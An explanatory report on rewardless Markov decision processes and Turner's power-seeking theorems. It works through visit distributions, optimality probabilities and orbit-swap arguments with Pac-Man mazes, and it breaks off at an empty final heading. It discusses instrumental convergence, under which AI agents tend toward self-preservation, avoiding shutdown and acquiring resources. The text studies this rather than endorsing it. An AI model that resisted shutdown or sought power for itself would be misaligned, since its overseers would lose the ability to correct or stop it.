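# Rewardless Markov Decision Processes: Which Actions Are Optimal for Most Reward Functions, with Pac-Man as the Example

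## Markov decision processes with and without a reward function

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each step, an agent, such as a person, robot or computer program, is in some state and picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state also has a number, its reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, typically starts from an MDP. A rewardless MDP keeps the states, actions and probabilities but has no rewards, so it describes an environment without specifying what is worth achieving in it.

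The standard example is a scene from the video game Pac-Man. The player stands in a corridor with a ghost just to the left, and touching the ghost ends the game. To the right the maze is open. If the game has no score, so that neither eating dots nor staying alive has any value in itself, no move is better than any other. But one can still apply every possible scoring rule to the same maze and ghosts, and ask which move is optimal under each. This approach goes back to Turner's *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), and the Pac-Man scene comes from later versions of that paper. When future reward counts nearly as much as present reward, most scoring rules make it optimal to go right. Going left leads to one game-over screen, where the player stays for ever, while going right keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach, and under most rules at least one of these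 is worth more.

### The model with a reward

A much smaller maze is enough to show the parts of a Markov decision process. It has four states: start, game over, room A and room B. The agent has two actions, left and right. From start, left leads to game over and right leads to room A. In room A, left runs into a wall, so the agent stays there, and right leads to room B. In room B, left leads back to room A and right runs into a wall. From game over, both actions lead to game over again.

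The transition function T specifies what follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In this maze, each action in a given state leads to a single next state, so the maze is deterministic. In general, T(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states, which can represent a ghost that turns at random.

A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. With two actions and four states there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies, although from start they produce only four different courses of events. A policy may also randomise between actions, but the agent never needs this to do as well as possible, because at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the standard textbook for this result.

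The reward function R assigns one number to each state. To compare courses of events that go on for ever, the model adds up their rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted return is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now if γ = 0.5, and a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third if γ = 0.99. The value of a policy at a state is the agent's expected return from starting there and following the policy. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy achieves there, and an optimal policy achieves the optimal value at every state. An action is optimal at a state if some optimal policy takes it there.

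Suppose that the reward is 0.6 at game over, 1 in room B, and 0 at start and in room A. A reward r that the agent collects at every step from now on adds up to r/(1 − γ), so the four courses from start have these returns:

| Course from start | Return | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then game over for ever | 0.6γ/(1 − γ) | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| Right, then stay in room A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then on to room B and stay | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0.50 | 8.10 |
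| Right, then back and forth between the rooms | γ²/(1 − γ²) | 0.33 | 4.26 |

At γ = 0.9, the optimal value of start is 8.1 and the optimal action is right. At γ = 0.5, the optimal action is left, because room B is one step further away than game over and the agent discounts the later reward too heavily for the extra step to be worthwhile. Left and right are equally good at γ = 0.6.

A quicker way to find the optimal action in a deterministic maze is to compare the optimal values of the next states, because the agent collects the reward of start whatever it does next. At γ = 0.9, game over is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6. Room B is worth 1/0.1 = 10, and room A, one step before it, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Since 9 is more than 6, the agent goes right.

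In an MDP the process never stops, so even after dying the player keeps receiving, at every step, whatever reward the reward function assigns to the game-over screen. Nothing in the model makes death bad in advance, so that reward can be the lowest in the game or the highest.

### The model without a reward

Without its four rewards, the small maze is a rewardless MDP, a triple ⟨S, A, T⟩ of states, actions and transition function. The first version of Turner's paper also included the discount factor γ in the definition. Later versions leave it out, which suits a study that varies γ as well as the rewards.

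The triple alone is enough to define two kinds of state. A terminal state is one that no action can leave, such as game over. A 1-cycle is a state in which some action lets the agent stay forever. Every terminal state is a 1-cycle, but rooms A and B are 1-cycles too, since the agent can stand against the wall indefinitely and is still free to walk away. Turner gives the example of a robot idling in the middle of a room, which is in a 1-cycle but can leave. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses "1-cycle" only for states that lead only to themselves, which this report calls terminal states. Separating terminal states from other 1-cycles matters because an agent in room A can still choose which of the two rooms to spend its time in, whereas an agent on the game-over screen has only one possible future.

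Markov decision processes without a reward function predate the question about Pac-Man. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote them as MDP\R and used them for problems in which a reward function exists but nobody can write it down. In their example, motorway driving, a competent driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else, but could not state the weights. Abbeel and Ng therefore had a program observe an expert and search for a reward function that would account for the expert's actions.

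*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) also uses an MDP without a reward function, but for a different purpose. It compares two reward functions in the same environment, a true one and an imperfect proxy, to determine when pursuing the proxy could make things worse according to the true one. In one example, a household robot earns reward only for cleaning the attic, while its owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The robot's reward function therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on the same kind of problem, uses the term "rewardless MDPs".

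Abbeel and Ng looked for a reward function that fits one expert, and Skalse and colleagues compared reward functions in pairs. Turner considers all the reward functions that an environment admits, and asks how they split between those that favor one action and those that favor another.

### Why the question is about shares

Requiring an action to be optimal for *some* reward function excludes nothing. If all four states in the small maze have the same reward c, every policy earns exactly c/(1 − γ), so every action in every state is optimal. Going left is also optimal when game over has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0. Anyone who doubts that survival is generally worthwhile can construct a similar reward function for any game.

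Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour encountered this early. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible explanation of an expert's behaviour, but a useless one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this as part of a wider problem called "degeneracy", in which a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal.

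Requiring an action to be optimal for *every* reward function is too strict. At start, right is suboptimal if the only reward is 1 on game over, and left is suboptimal if the only reward is 1 on room B, so neither action meets the requirement. A similar pair of reward functions exists in any environment where two actions lead to separate futures.

The two actions can still differ in how many reward functions favour each. Constant reward functions, which were a problem for the first test, don't affect this comparison. A reward function for four states is a list of four numbers, so it is a point in four-dimensional space. The constant ones form a line in that space, and a line has no volume. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats utility functions, which rank final outcomes, in a similar way. He gives probability zero to those that value every outcome alike,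 reasoning that a system with such a function in effect has no goals and hardly counts as an agent.

Adding the same number to every state's reward changes the value of all policies equally, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number scales the differences between those values by the same factor. Neither change affects which actions are optimal, so we can restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1 without losing any pattern of optimal behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions still remain, so a share of them is undefined until we specify how to measure it.

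### Where the question came from

The count gives mathematical form to an informal claim about artificial agents. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopted the idea but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that people file tax returns whatever their other goals are, but we don't say they have a drive to do so. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some things raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is survival. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve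 it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own survival.

Bostrom claims in one sentence both that certain things would be useful for many goals and that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these claims. A count of reward functions bears directly on the first, but it bears on the second only with further premises about what goals agents have and how they act on them. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis, states it in a form closer to a count, saying that something is a convergent instrumental goal if *most* final goals make it rational to pursue it.

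When Turner wrote in 2019, AI researchers openly disagreed about whether machines would seek power. Some held that the idea merely projects human urges onto machines. Turner illustrated instrumental convergence with an example that doesn't depend on urges. Someone who has to travel as fast as possible to a randomly chosen point on Earth will probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. The first step is mostly the same whatever the destination, because of how roads, airports and oceans are laid out. Turner proposed to study such regularities in MDPs, where the transition function corresponds to the layout and the reward function to the destination.

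His first version covered only deterministic environments and assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The work grew into Turner, Smith and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The later theory also allows random transitions and no longer assumes independent, identically distributed rewards. Its main results are for environments with certain symmetries, where Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They find such symmetries in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed.

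### Working assumptions

The basic theory rests on four assumptions. The first is that the environment has finitely many states. This is reasonable for Pac-Man, since a screen of fixed size can show only finitely many pictures.

The agent also observes the state completely. In Pac-Man, the state is the whole screen, including the maze, the remaining dots and the position of every ghost. If the ghosts' next step depended on a hidden timer, two identical screens could have different futures, so the state would have to include the timer for the model to apply.

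Reward depends only on the state, so pressing left earns nothing in itself and only the resulting screen counts. A reward function can give a point for never having turned back only if the screen records past turns. Agents in this literature maximise a discounted sum of rewards collected moment by moment, which Tarsney regards as a real restriction. He works instead with finite decision trees, in which an agent may value the final outcomes in any way.

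Finally, the theory assumes that the agent acts optimally. It describes the best actions under each reward function, and an agent that has learned to play fairly well may act differently. Turner acknowledges that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal in complicated environments. He still expects the main conclusions to apply in these cases, but the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments.

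## What the dynamics alone determine

Only four courses of events are possible from the start of the small maze. How often each one passes through each state depends on the maze and the discount factor, not on the rewards. One can therefore compute these numbers before choosing a reward function and reuse them for every one.

### Counting discounted visits

The visit distribution of a policy, from a given start state, is a list with one number for each state: how many visits the agent can expect to pay to it, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. In symbols,

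f = eₛ + γMeₛ + γ²M²eₛ + …

Here eₛ is a list with 1 for the start state s and 0 for every other state, and M is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. Mᵗeₛ then lists the probability of being in each state after t steps. For the small maze at γ = 0.9, the four visit distributions are:

| Course from start | Start | Game over | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then game over for ever | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
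| Right, then stay in room A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Right, then on to room B and stay | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Right, then back and forth between the rooms | 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.26 |

Every row adds up to 10 because the agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Despite its name, a visit distribution is not a probability distribution unless one multiplies it by 1 − γ.

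The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the state's entry in the visit distribution f times its reward. This is the dot product f·r, where r is the vector of rewards. With the earlier rewards of 0.6 for game over, 1 for room B and 0 elsewhere, the first row gives 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 and the third gives 8.1, as before. The formula works because the expected reward at step t is the sum, over all states, of the probability of being in that state times its reward. Adding up the discounted terms by state instead of by step gives f·r.

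The same method works when transitions are random, but the entries change. If going right from start led to the game-over screen one time in five, the second row would become 1, 1.8, 7.2 and 0.

An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so these policies produce finitely many visit distributions from a start state. There are often many fewer distributions than policies. The maze has 16 policies but only four rows, because many policies differ only in states that the agent never reaches. Policies that randomise add only weighted averages of the rows, which can't have a higher value than the best row. For a given start state and discount factor, the dynamics therefore determine a finite list of vectors f. The reward function r only determines which of them is best, and the optimal value is the largest f·r.

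### Courses that are never the single best

Some of the agent's options are redundant. Turner illustrates this with a small two-part example. On the left, the agent can stay in the lower state or move to the upper one, from which it can only come back down. On the right, it can stay in either state or move between them.

From the lower-left state the menu has two vectors. Written as (visits to the lower state, visits to the upper state), they are:

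- stay: (1/(1 − γ), 0), or (10, 0) at γ = 0.9
- alternate: (1/(1 − γ²), γ/(1 − γ²)), or about (5.26, 4.74)

From the lower-right state the agent has the same two courses and a third:

- move up and stay there: (1, γ/(1 − γ)), or (1, 9)

On the left, alternating is the best course whenever the upper state has the higher reward, because the agent can't visit it any other way. On the right, alternating is never the single best course. If the upper state has reward 1 and the lower state 0, alternating yields 4.74, but moving up and staying yields 9. With the rewards swapped, alternating yields 5.26 and staying put yields 10. If both states have reward 1, all three courses yield 10.

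The same holds for any pair of rewards, because the alternating vector is a weighted average of the other two, with weight γ/(1 + γ) on staying and 1/(1 + γ) on moving up. Its value is the same weighted average of their values, so it can't exceed the larger one. Turner compares this to choosing between chocolate and bananas. If each has a fixed reward, taking half of each is never strictly better than taking only the better one.

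A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if, for some reward function and some γ between 0 and 1, it has strictly higher value than every other visit distribution from the same state. Otherwise it is *dominated*. In the small maze, alternating between the rooms is dominated and the other three courses are non-dominated. A dominated course can still tie for the highest value, as alternating does when both rooms have the same reward.

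Deleting the dominated vectors does not change the optimal value for any reward function. Suppose a dominated vector ties for the highest value under some reward function. A slight change to the rewards can break the tie while keeping the lower-valued vectors below the tied ones. One of the tied vectors is then strictly best, so it is non-dominated, and it already had the highest value under the original rewards. Turner suggests that searching only the non-dominated vectors could speed up the computation of optimal values for many reward functions in one environment.

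A course's vector is non-dominated if the course visits some state more than any other course does, because a reward of 1 on that state and 0 elsewhere makes the course strictly best. So for any state the agent has some chance of reaching, at least one non-dominated course visits it. Deleting dominated vectors therefore removes some ways of dividing time between states without making any state unreachable.

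At any fixed discount factor, the non-dominated vectors are exactly the corners of the shape that the menu spans. Turner (2022) proves in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that a non-dominated vector is never a weighted average of other vectors on the menu. The reverse is also true. If a point lies outside the shape spanned by the other points, some flat surface separates it from them, and the direction perpendicular to that surface is a reward vector for which the point is strictly best. Turner mistakenly says that the reverse fails, and offers the points (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6) as a counterexample. He claims that the middle point is dominated without being an average of the others, but it is one sixth of the first plus five sixths of the third.

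### How the menu divides up the reward functions

The reward vectors r for which a visit distribution f is optimal form a convex cone. They are the vectors that satisfy f·r ≥ f′·r for every other f′ on the menu, and each of these inequalities holds on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The region is convex because if f is optimal under two reward functions, it is also optimal under any weighted average of them. It is a cone because f stays optimal when the reward function is multiplied by a positive number.

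In the small maze, write g, a and b for the rewards of game over, room A and room B. At γ = 0.9 the three non-dominated courses are optimal under these conditions:

| Course from start | Optimal when |
|---|---|
| Left, then game over for ever | g ≥ a and g ≥ 0.1a + 0.9b |
| Right, then stay in room A | a ≥ g and a ≥ b |
| Right, then on to room B and stay | b ≥ a and 0.1a + 0.9b ≥ g |

The reward of start doesn't appear, because all courses visit start equally often. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the cones unchanged too, because all visit distributions have the same total.

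The cones can therefore be drawn in a plane by subtracting a from all three rewards and using the two remaining numbers, g − a and b − a, as coordinates. They become three wedges that meet at the point where game over and both rooms have equal rewards. Going back and forth is optimal only on the line between the two rooms' wedges, where a = b and g is no higher.

Turner shows that this holds in general. The cone of a non-dominated vector always has some volume, while the reward functions for which two different vectors tie lie on a flat boundary with no volume. So at any discount factor between 0 and 1, almost every reward function has exactly one optimal visit distribution from each state. The cones of the non-dominated vectors fill the space of reward functions and overlap only at their edges, but the share of the space each cone fills depends on how one measures it.

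### Where the agent spends its time in the long run

The entries of a visit distribution sum to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying the vector by 1 − γ keeps the sum at 1. For the course that ends in room B, the scaled entries are 0.1, 0, 0.09 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9, and about 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.98 at γ = 0.99. In the limit, all the weight is on room B.

The limit of (1 − γ)f as γ goes to 1 is a *recurrent state distribution*, or RSD. It gives the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state. Its dot product with the reward vector is the policy's long-run average reward, and a policy that maximises this average is average-optimal.

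In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, an agent that follows a fixed rule must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. Each RSD therefore spreads its weight evenly over the states of one cycle. Going back and forth between rooms A and B gives each room a weight of one half. A 1-cycle, such as staying in game over or in room A, gives that state a weight of 1.

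Domination also applies to RSDs. If the agent can reach a 1-cycle with certainty and stays there, the resulting RSD is always non-dominated, because no other RSD puts all its weight on that state. In Turner's example, the lower-left state has the RSDs (1, 0) and (½, ½), both non-dominated. The lower-right state has (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), the last of which is dominated.

Two routes of different lengths to the same room have different visit distributions but the same RSD, because taking the limit discards the steps along the way. If a corridor added a hundred steps between rooms A and B, the discounted visits to room B at γ = 0.9 would fall from 8.1 to about 0.0002, but the RSD would still put all its weight on room B.

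### The same idea in planning under uncertain rewards

Visit distributions were in use before the question about power-seeking arose. One standard way to solve an MDP is linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives both forms of the program. In the first, the unknowns are the values of the states, and the rewards appear in the constraints. In the second, called the dual, the unknowns are the discounted visits to each pair of state and action, and the program maximises the dot product of these visits and the rewards.

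The constraints of the dual contain no rewards. They require only that visits be non-negative and that the visits to each state equal its share of the starting position plus γ times the visits that lead into it. In the course that ends in room B, for example, the agent moves into B from 0.9 visits to room A and 8.1 visits to B itself, and 0.9 × (0.9 + 8.1) = 8.1. The constraints thus describe everything that the dynamics allow, and the reward function only determines which of the allowed points is best.

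Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, used this structure to plan for a user whose preferences are only partly known, so that many reward functions remain possible. A policy's regret is its loss compared with the best policy for the user's true rewards. Regan and Boutilier looked for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the smallest maximum loss across the possible reward functions. Regret is always measured against a policy that is optimal for one of these reward functions, so it is enough to list those optimal policies.

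Regan and Boutilier call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one possible reward function. Every policy meets this definition if constant reward functions are allowed, because all policies are optimal when the reward is constant. Turner instead requires the policy to be strictly better than all the others for at least one reward function.

Their experiments also show how large a finite set of nondominated policies can be. On randomly generated MDPs with 64 states, they varied the number of independent numbers in the reward function. With two numbers, the average count of nondominated policies was 2.05. With eight, it was 6,116, and the average time needed to find them rose from about one second to more than 22 hours. The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on two features of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average count only from 3.5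 to 11.3. A rewardless MDP with 64 states leaves 64 numbers free, so listing all its nondominated policies may be infeasible even though the set is finite. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier later found the full set generally too large to be of much help and turned to approximations that add and remove policies as the program learns more about the user.

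Oh and Kim made the search faster by using the geometry. Their program starts from one reward function, finds its optimal policy and computes the boundaries of the region where that policy stays optimal. It then steps across each boundary into the neighbouring region and repeats until it finds no new policies. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, but that number can still be very large.

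### Learning the dynamics before the reward

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. A learning program has to discover them, and it can do so before it is given any rewards. An early step was the successor representation, introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993). It describes each state by the states that tend to follow it, which for a fixed policy is the visit distribution from that state. Dayan showed that a program can learn this distribution by temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly adjusts the estimate at one state towards the estimate at the next. If the rewards change, the dot product of the visit distribution and the new rewards gives the policy's new value without further learning. But a policy other than the one followed during learning may be better under the new rewards.

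Preparing for every possible reward function takes more exploration, and Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculated how much more in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, an agent first explores for a number of episodes without any reward. Then, without exploring further, it must compute a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives, even one chosen by an opponent.

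During exploration, for each state and time step, the algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise, then learns a policy that gets there as often as possible. It then runs policies chosen at random from those it has learned and estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded results. It can ignore states that are almost unreachable. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, rewards there barely affect the value of any policy.

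The number of episodes needed depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the episode length H and the permitted shortfall from the optimal value, ε. Ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the algorithm needs H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can succeed in general with fewer than about H²S²A/ε². When the reward function is known in advance, about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough. Not knowing it therefore multiplies the necessary exploration by roughly the number of states, so an environment with 100 states needs about 100 times as many episodes. Later algorithms, which *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews, reduced the dependence on episode length, but their bounds still contain S².

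Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to do the same in environments too large for tables, and without the planning that Jin and colleagues' agent does after it receives its reward. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes the resulting agents, called behavioral foundation models. They train on recorded transitions, without rewards, from one fixed MDP. They then produce an approximately optimal policy for any reward function in a broad family as soon as it is given.

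Many of these agents learn *successor measures*. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) defines one as the expected discounted number of visits to each state, given a start state, a first action and a policy to follow afterwards. This is a visit distribution with the first action specified separately. With 10,000 states and four actions, an exact table would have 400 million entries for every policy, so the forward-backward method replaces the table with two neural networks. One turns a state, an action and a task description into a short vector, and the other turns a possible future state into a vector of the same length. The dot product of the two vectors approximates the entry in the table. The task description is itself a short vector, which the agent computes from the reward function. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the dot product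 of the first network's output with this task vector estimates the value of an action, so the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate.

This compression limits which reward functions a zero-shot agent is guaranteed to optimize. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the agent's policy is optimal if the reward function is a weighted sum of the features that the agent has learned. That guarantee is narrower than the description in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), which says that zero-shot reinforcement learning produces an agent that can solve any task in its environment. With 100 features and 10,000 states, the weighted sums form a 100-dimensional slice of a 10,000-dimensional space, and this slice has zero volume. The agent may still do well on rewards close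 to the slice, which may include most of the tasks that people care about, but it is not guaranteed to find the optimal policy for a reward function picked at random.

The agent must also find out what the reward function is. Bagot and Lefort (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that current methods assume a set of states labelled with their rewards. No such set exists if the reward comes from, for example, a user's reactions as the agent acts. Their agent tries policies it has already learned and uses the rewards it observes to choose which policy to try next, until it settles on the best one.

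## What "most reward functions" means

We can't use ordinary volume to compare the cones of reward functions that favour different courses of action, because each cone extends without limit and so has infinite volume. Restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 makes the volumes finite, but comparing them then assumes that all reward functions in that range are equally likely. One solution is to state the assumed probabilities explicitly, as a distribution over reward functions. The other is to take one reward function at a time and count how many rearrangements of its rewards favour each course of action.

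### Drawing rewards from a distribution

In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Turner explained what he meant by saying that optimal policies "tend" to do something. If you picked a goal at random, which way would you expect it to go? Turner and colleagues make this precise with the *optimality probability* of an action. Suppose we draw a reward function R from a distribution D. The optimality probability of action a, at state s and discount factor γ, is

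P(some policy that is optimal for R at γ takes a in s).

The usual choice of D draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution X, so the rewards are IID (independent and identically distributed). If X is uniform between 0 and 1, D is the maximum-entropy distribution, and choosing it means assuming as little as possible about the rewards beyond their range.

In the small maze we can calculate the probability by hand. Let g, a and b again be the rewards of game over, room A and room B. At γ = 0.9, left is optimal when g is at least m, the larger of a and 0.1a + 0.9b. Since g is uniform, the chance of this for a given m is 1 − m, so the overall probability is 1 minus the average of m.

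- If room A is at least as good as room B, m equals a, the larger of the two rewards.
- If room B is better, m equals b − 0.1(b − a), slightly less than the larger reward.

The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. The amount by which b exceeds a, counted as zero when it doesn't, averages 1/6. So m averages 2/3 − 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.65, which gives left an optimality probability of 35% and right 65%.

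The probability that left is optimal changes slightly with X, and is 34.8% when rewards come from a normal distribution. For any continuous X, it is at least one third, because left is always optimal when game over has the highest of the three rewards, which happens a third of the time. It is at most one half, because left is never optimal when room A has a higher reward than game over, which happens half the time. So no continuous IID distribution makes left more likely to be optimal than right in this maze.

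### Estimating the probability by sampling

Larger environments rarely allow a calculation by hand, but a short program can estimate the optimality probability of each action at a state s:

1. Draw a number from X for each state.
2. Solve the resulting MDP by computing the optimal value of every state.
3. For each action at s, compute the expected optimal value of the next state. Add one to the tally of every action that reaches the highest figure.
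4. Repeat this N times and divide each tally by N.

The second step takes nearly all the computation. If the list of non-dominated visit distributions is short, the program can instead compute each one's dot product with the rewards. For the small maze, this takes only three dot products per draw.

If the true probability is p, the standard error of an estimate from N draws is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 10,000 draws this is at most 0.005, so an estimate is usually within one percentage point of the truth. For left in the small maze, 95% of runs would give a figure between about 34.1% and 35.9%. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The error doesn't depend on the number of states, so a large environment needs no more draws than a small one, although each draw takes longer to solve.

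Probabilities are harder to estimate for actions that are rarely optimal. An action that is optimal for one reward function in a thousand will turn up about ten times in 10,000 draws, give or take six. If an action never turns up in those draws, we can say with 95% confidence only that its probability of being optimal is below about 0.03%. Turner and colleagues have published code that computes optimality probabilities for small deterministic environments with uniform rewards.

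An action counts if *some* optimal policy takes it, so when two actions tie for optimal, both count. With a continuous X, different visit distributions almost never tie, which is why the figures for left and right in the maze add up to 100%. But actions that lead to the same visit distribution always tie. On the game-over screen, left and right both lead back to that screen, so each has an optimality probability of 1. A program has to treat values that differ only by rounding error as equal, or it will miss such ties.

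Ties are common when rewards can take only a few values. Suppose a separate coin toss gives each state in the maze a reward of 0 or 1. Left is optimal in five of the eight equally likely combinations of rewards for game over and the two rooms, and right is optimal in six. These counts add up to more than eight because left and right tie in three combinations.

### Rearranging a single reward function

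Someone free to choose the distribution D can get any answer because, as Turner and colleagues point out, D can put all its probability on one reward function that favours left or on one that favours right. They still want to say that right is optimal for more reward functions, and their second definition lets them do so without choosing D.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions we can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. If there are d states and each has a different reward, the orbit has d! members. A function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the others has an orbit of d members, and the orbit of a constant function contains only that function.

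Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that can end in three ways. If the player goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or with an apple. The player cares only about how the game ends, which corresponds to maximising long-run average reward. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order:

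| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six arrangements and survival in four. Any three different numbers would give the same result, since only their order matters here.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot. Members for which the two actions are equally good abstain. "Most reward functions favour right over left" then means that, for *every* reward function R,

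(members of R's orbit for which right is strictly better) ≥ (members of R's orbit for which left is strictly better).

The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions. A distribution's orbit contains every distribution made by rearranging which state gets which part of it. Each distribution in the orbit counts toward the action that has the higher optimality probability under it.

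The sign has to be ≥ because the vote is 0 to 0 for a constant reward function. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) explains the definition correctly in words but prints a strict inequality in the formula. As printed, the formula would not hold for any pair of actions.

### The swap argument

We can tell whether most reward functions in an orbit favor survival without listing them all. If a reward function makes immediate death strictly best, swapping that death's reward with the reward of an outcome the player can reach only by surviving makes survival strictly best, because getting the highest reward now requires surviving. In Turner's example on AXRP, the other outcome is a death on level 53.

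Making the same swap twice restores the original rewards, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each member of the orbit that favours death therefore has its own partner that favours survival, which means at least as many members favour survival as favour death. This holds for any starting reward function, even one designed to make death best.

Survival is therefore at least as good as death in at least half of every orbit, counting ties. For instance, utilities of 10, 10 and 0 can be arranged in three ways. Survival is strictly better in one arrangement and ties with death in the other two, so death is never strictly better, but survival is strictly better in only a third of the orbit.

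The argument doesn't work in reverse. Swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry in the fifth row of the table gives the sixth row, where the apple is still best. No single swap turns every arrangement that favours survival into one that favours death, because survival has two outcomes and death has only one.

### From at least half to n to one

With two surviving outcomes, there are two possible swaps. In the first row of the table, 10, 5, 0, exchanging ghost and cherry gives 5, 10, 0, and exchanging ghost and apple gives 0, 5, 10. The same swaps turn the second row into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. These four results are exactly the four rows in which survival is best. They are all different because the position of the highest reward shows which swap produced the row, and undoing that swap gives back the original.

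Turner makes this argument in his essay *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, using an example in which an agent can either take candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. If n different rearrangements each turn every reward function that favours A over B into one that favours B over A, and no two of them ever produce the same reward function, then every orbit contains at least n times as many reward functions that favour B as favour A. This settled whether several such rearrangements guarantee a larger majority, which the 2021 paper had left open.

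When there is one death, n surviving outcomes and a unique highest reward, survival is best in exactly n out of every n + 1 arrangements of the rewards. There are (n + 1)! ways to arrange n + 1 different rewards, and the highest one falls on each outcome in n! of them. Survival is best in 99% of arrangements with 99 surviving outcomes and 99.9% with 999. If several outcomes share the highest reward, death is never strictly best. The bound of n to one still holds, but the exact share no longer does, because some arrangements are ties.

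The theorem's bound is slightly too low when there are several ways to die. With two deaths and 51 surviving outcomes, we can match 25 separate pairs of surviving outcomes to the pair of deaths, which guarantees a ratio of at least 25 to 1, or about 96.15% of the orbit. Counting directly, a unique highest reward falls on a surviving outcome in 51 of 53 cases, or about 96.23%. In his essay, Turner conjectured that the corresponding fraction holds more generally, with "things" the agent can do in place of single outcomes, but he had not yet worked out the proof.

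### Combining majorities

Two claims can each be true for most reward functions without both being true for most of them at once. In the table, the cherry is better than the ghost in three of the six rows, and so is the apple. Each claim passes the "at least half" test, but both are true in only two rows, where the ghost has utility 0. Turner and colleagues give the same warning about comparing three states in pairs.

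A majority claim also covers only one choice in one situation. Turner argues in his essay that this limitation is less serious than it looks, because if death is strictly suboptimal for 99.99% of a reward function's variants, those same variants make it optimal to try to avoid death wherever the agent is. That is true only while the better outcomes can still be reached. In the third row of the table, where the cherry is worth 10, the ghost 5 and the apple 0, the player should survive at first, but if the cherry disappears, dying becomes the better choice.

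### How the two definitions are related

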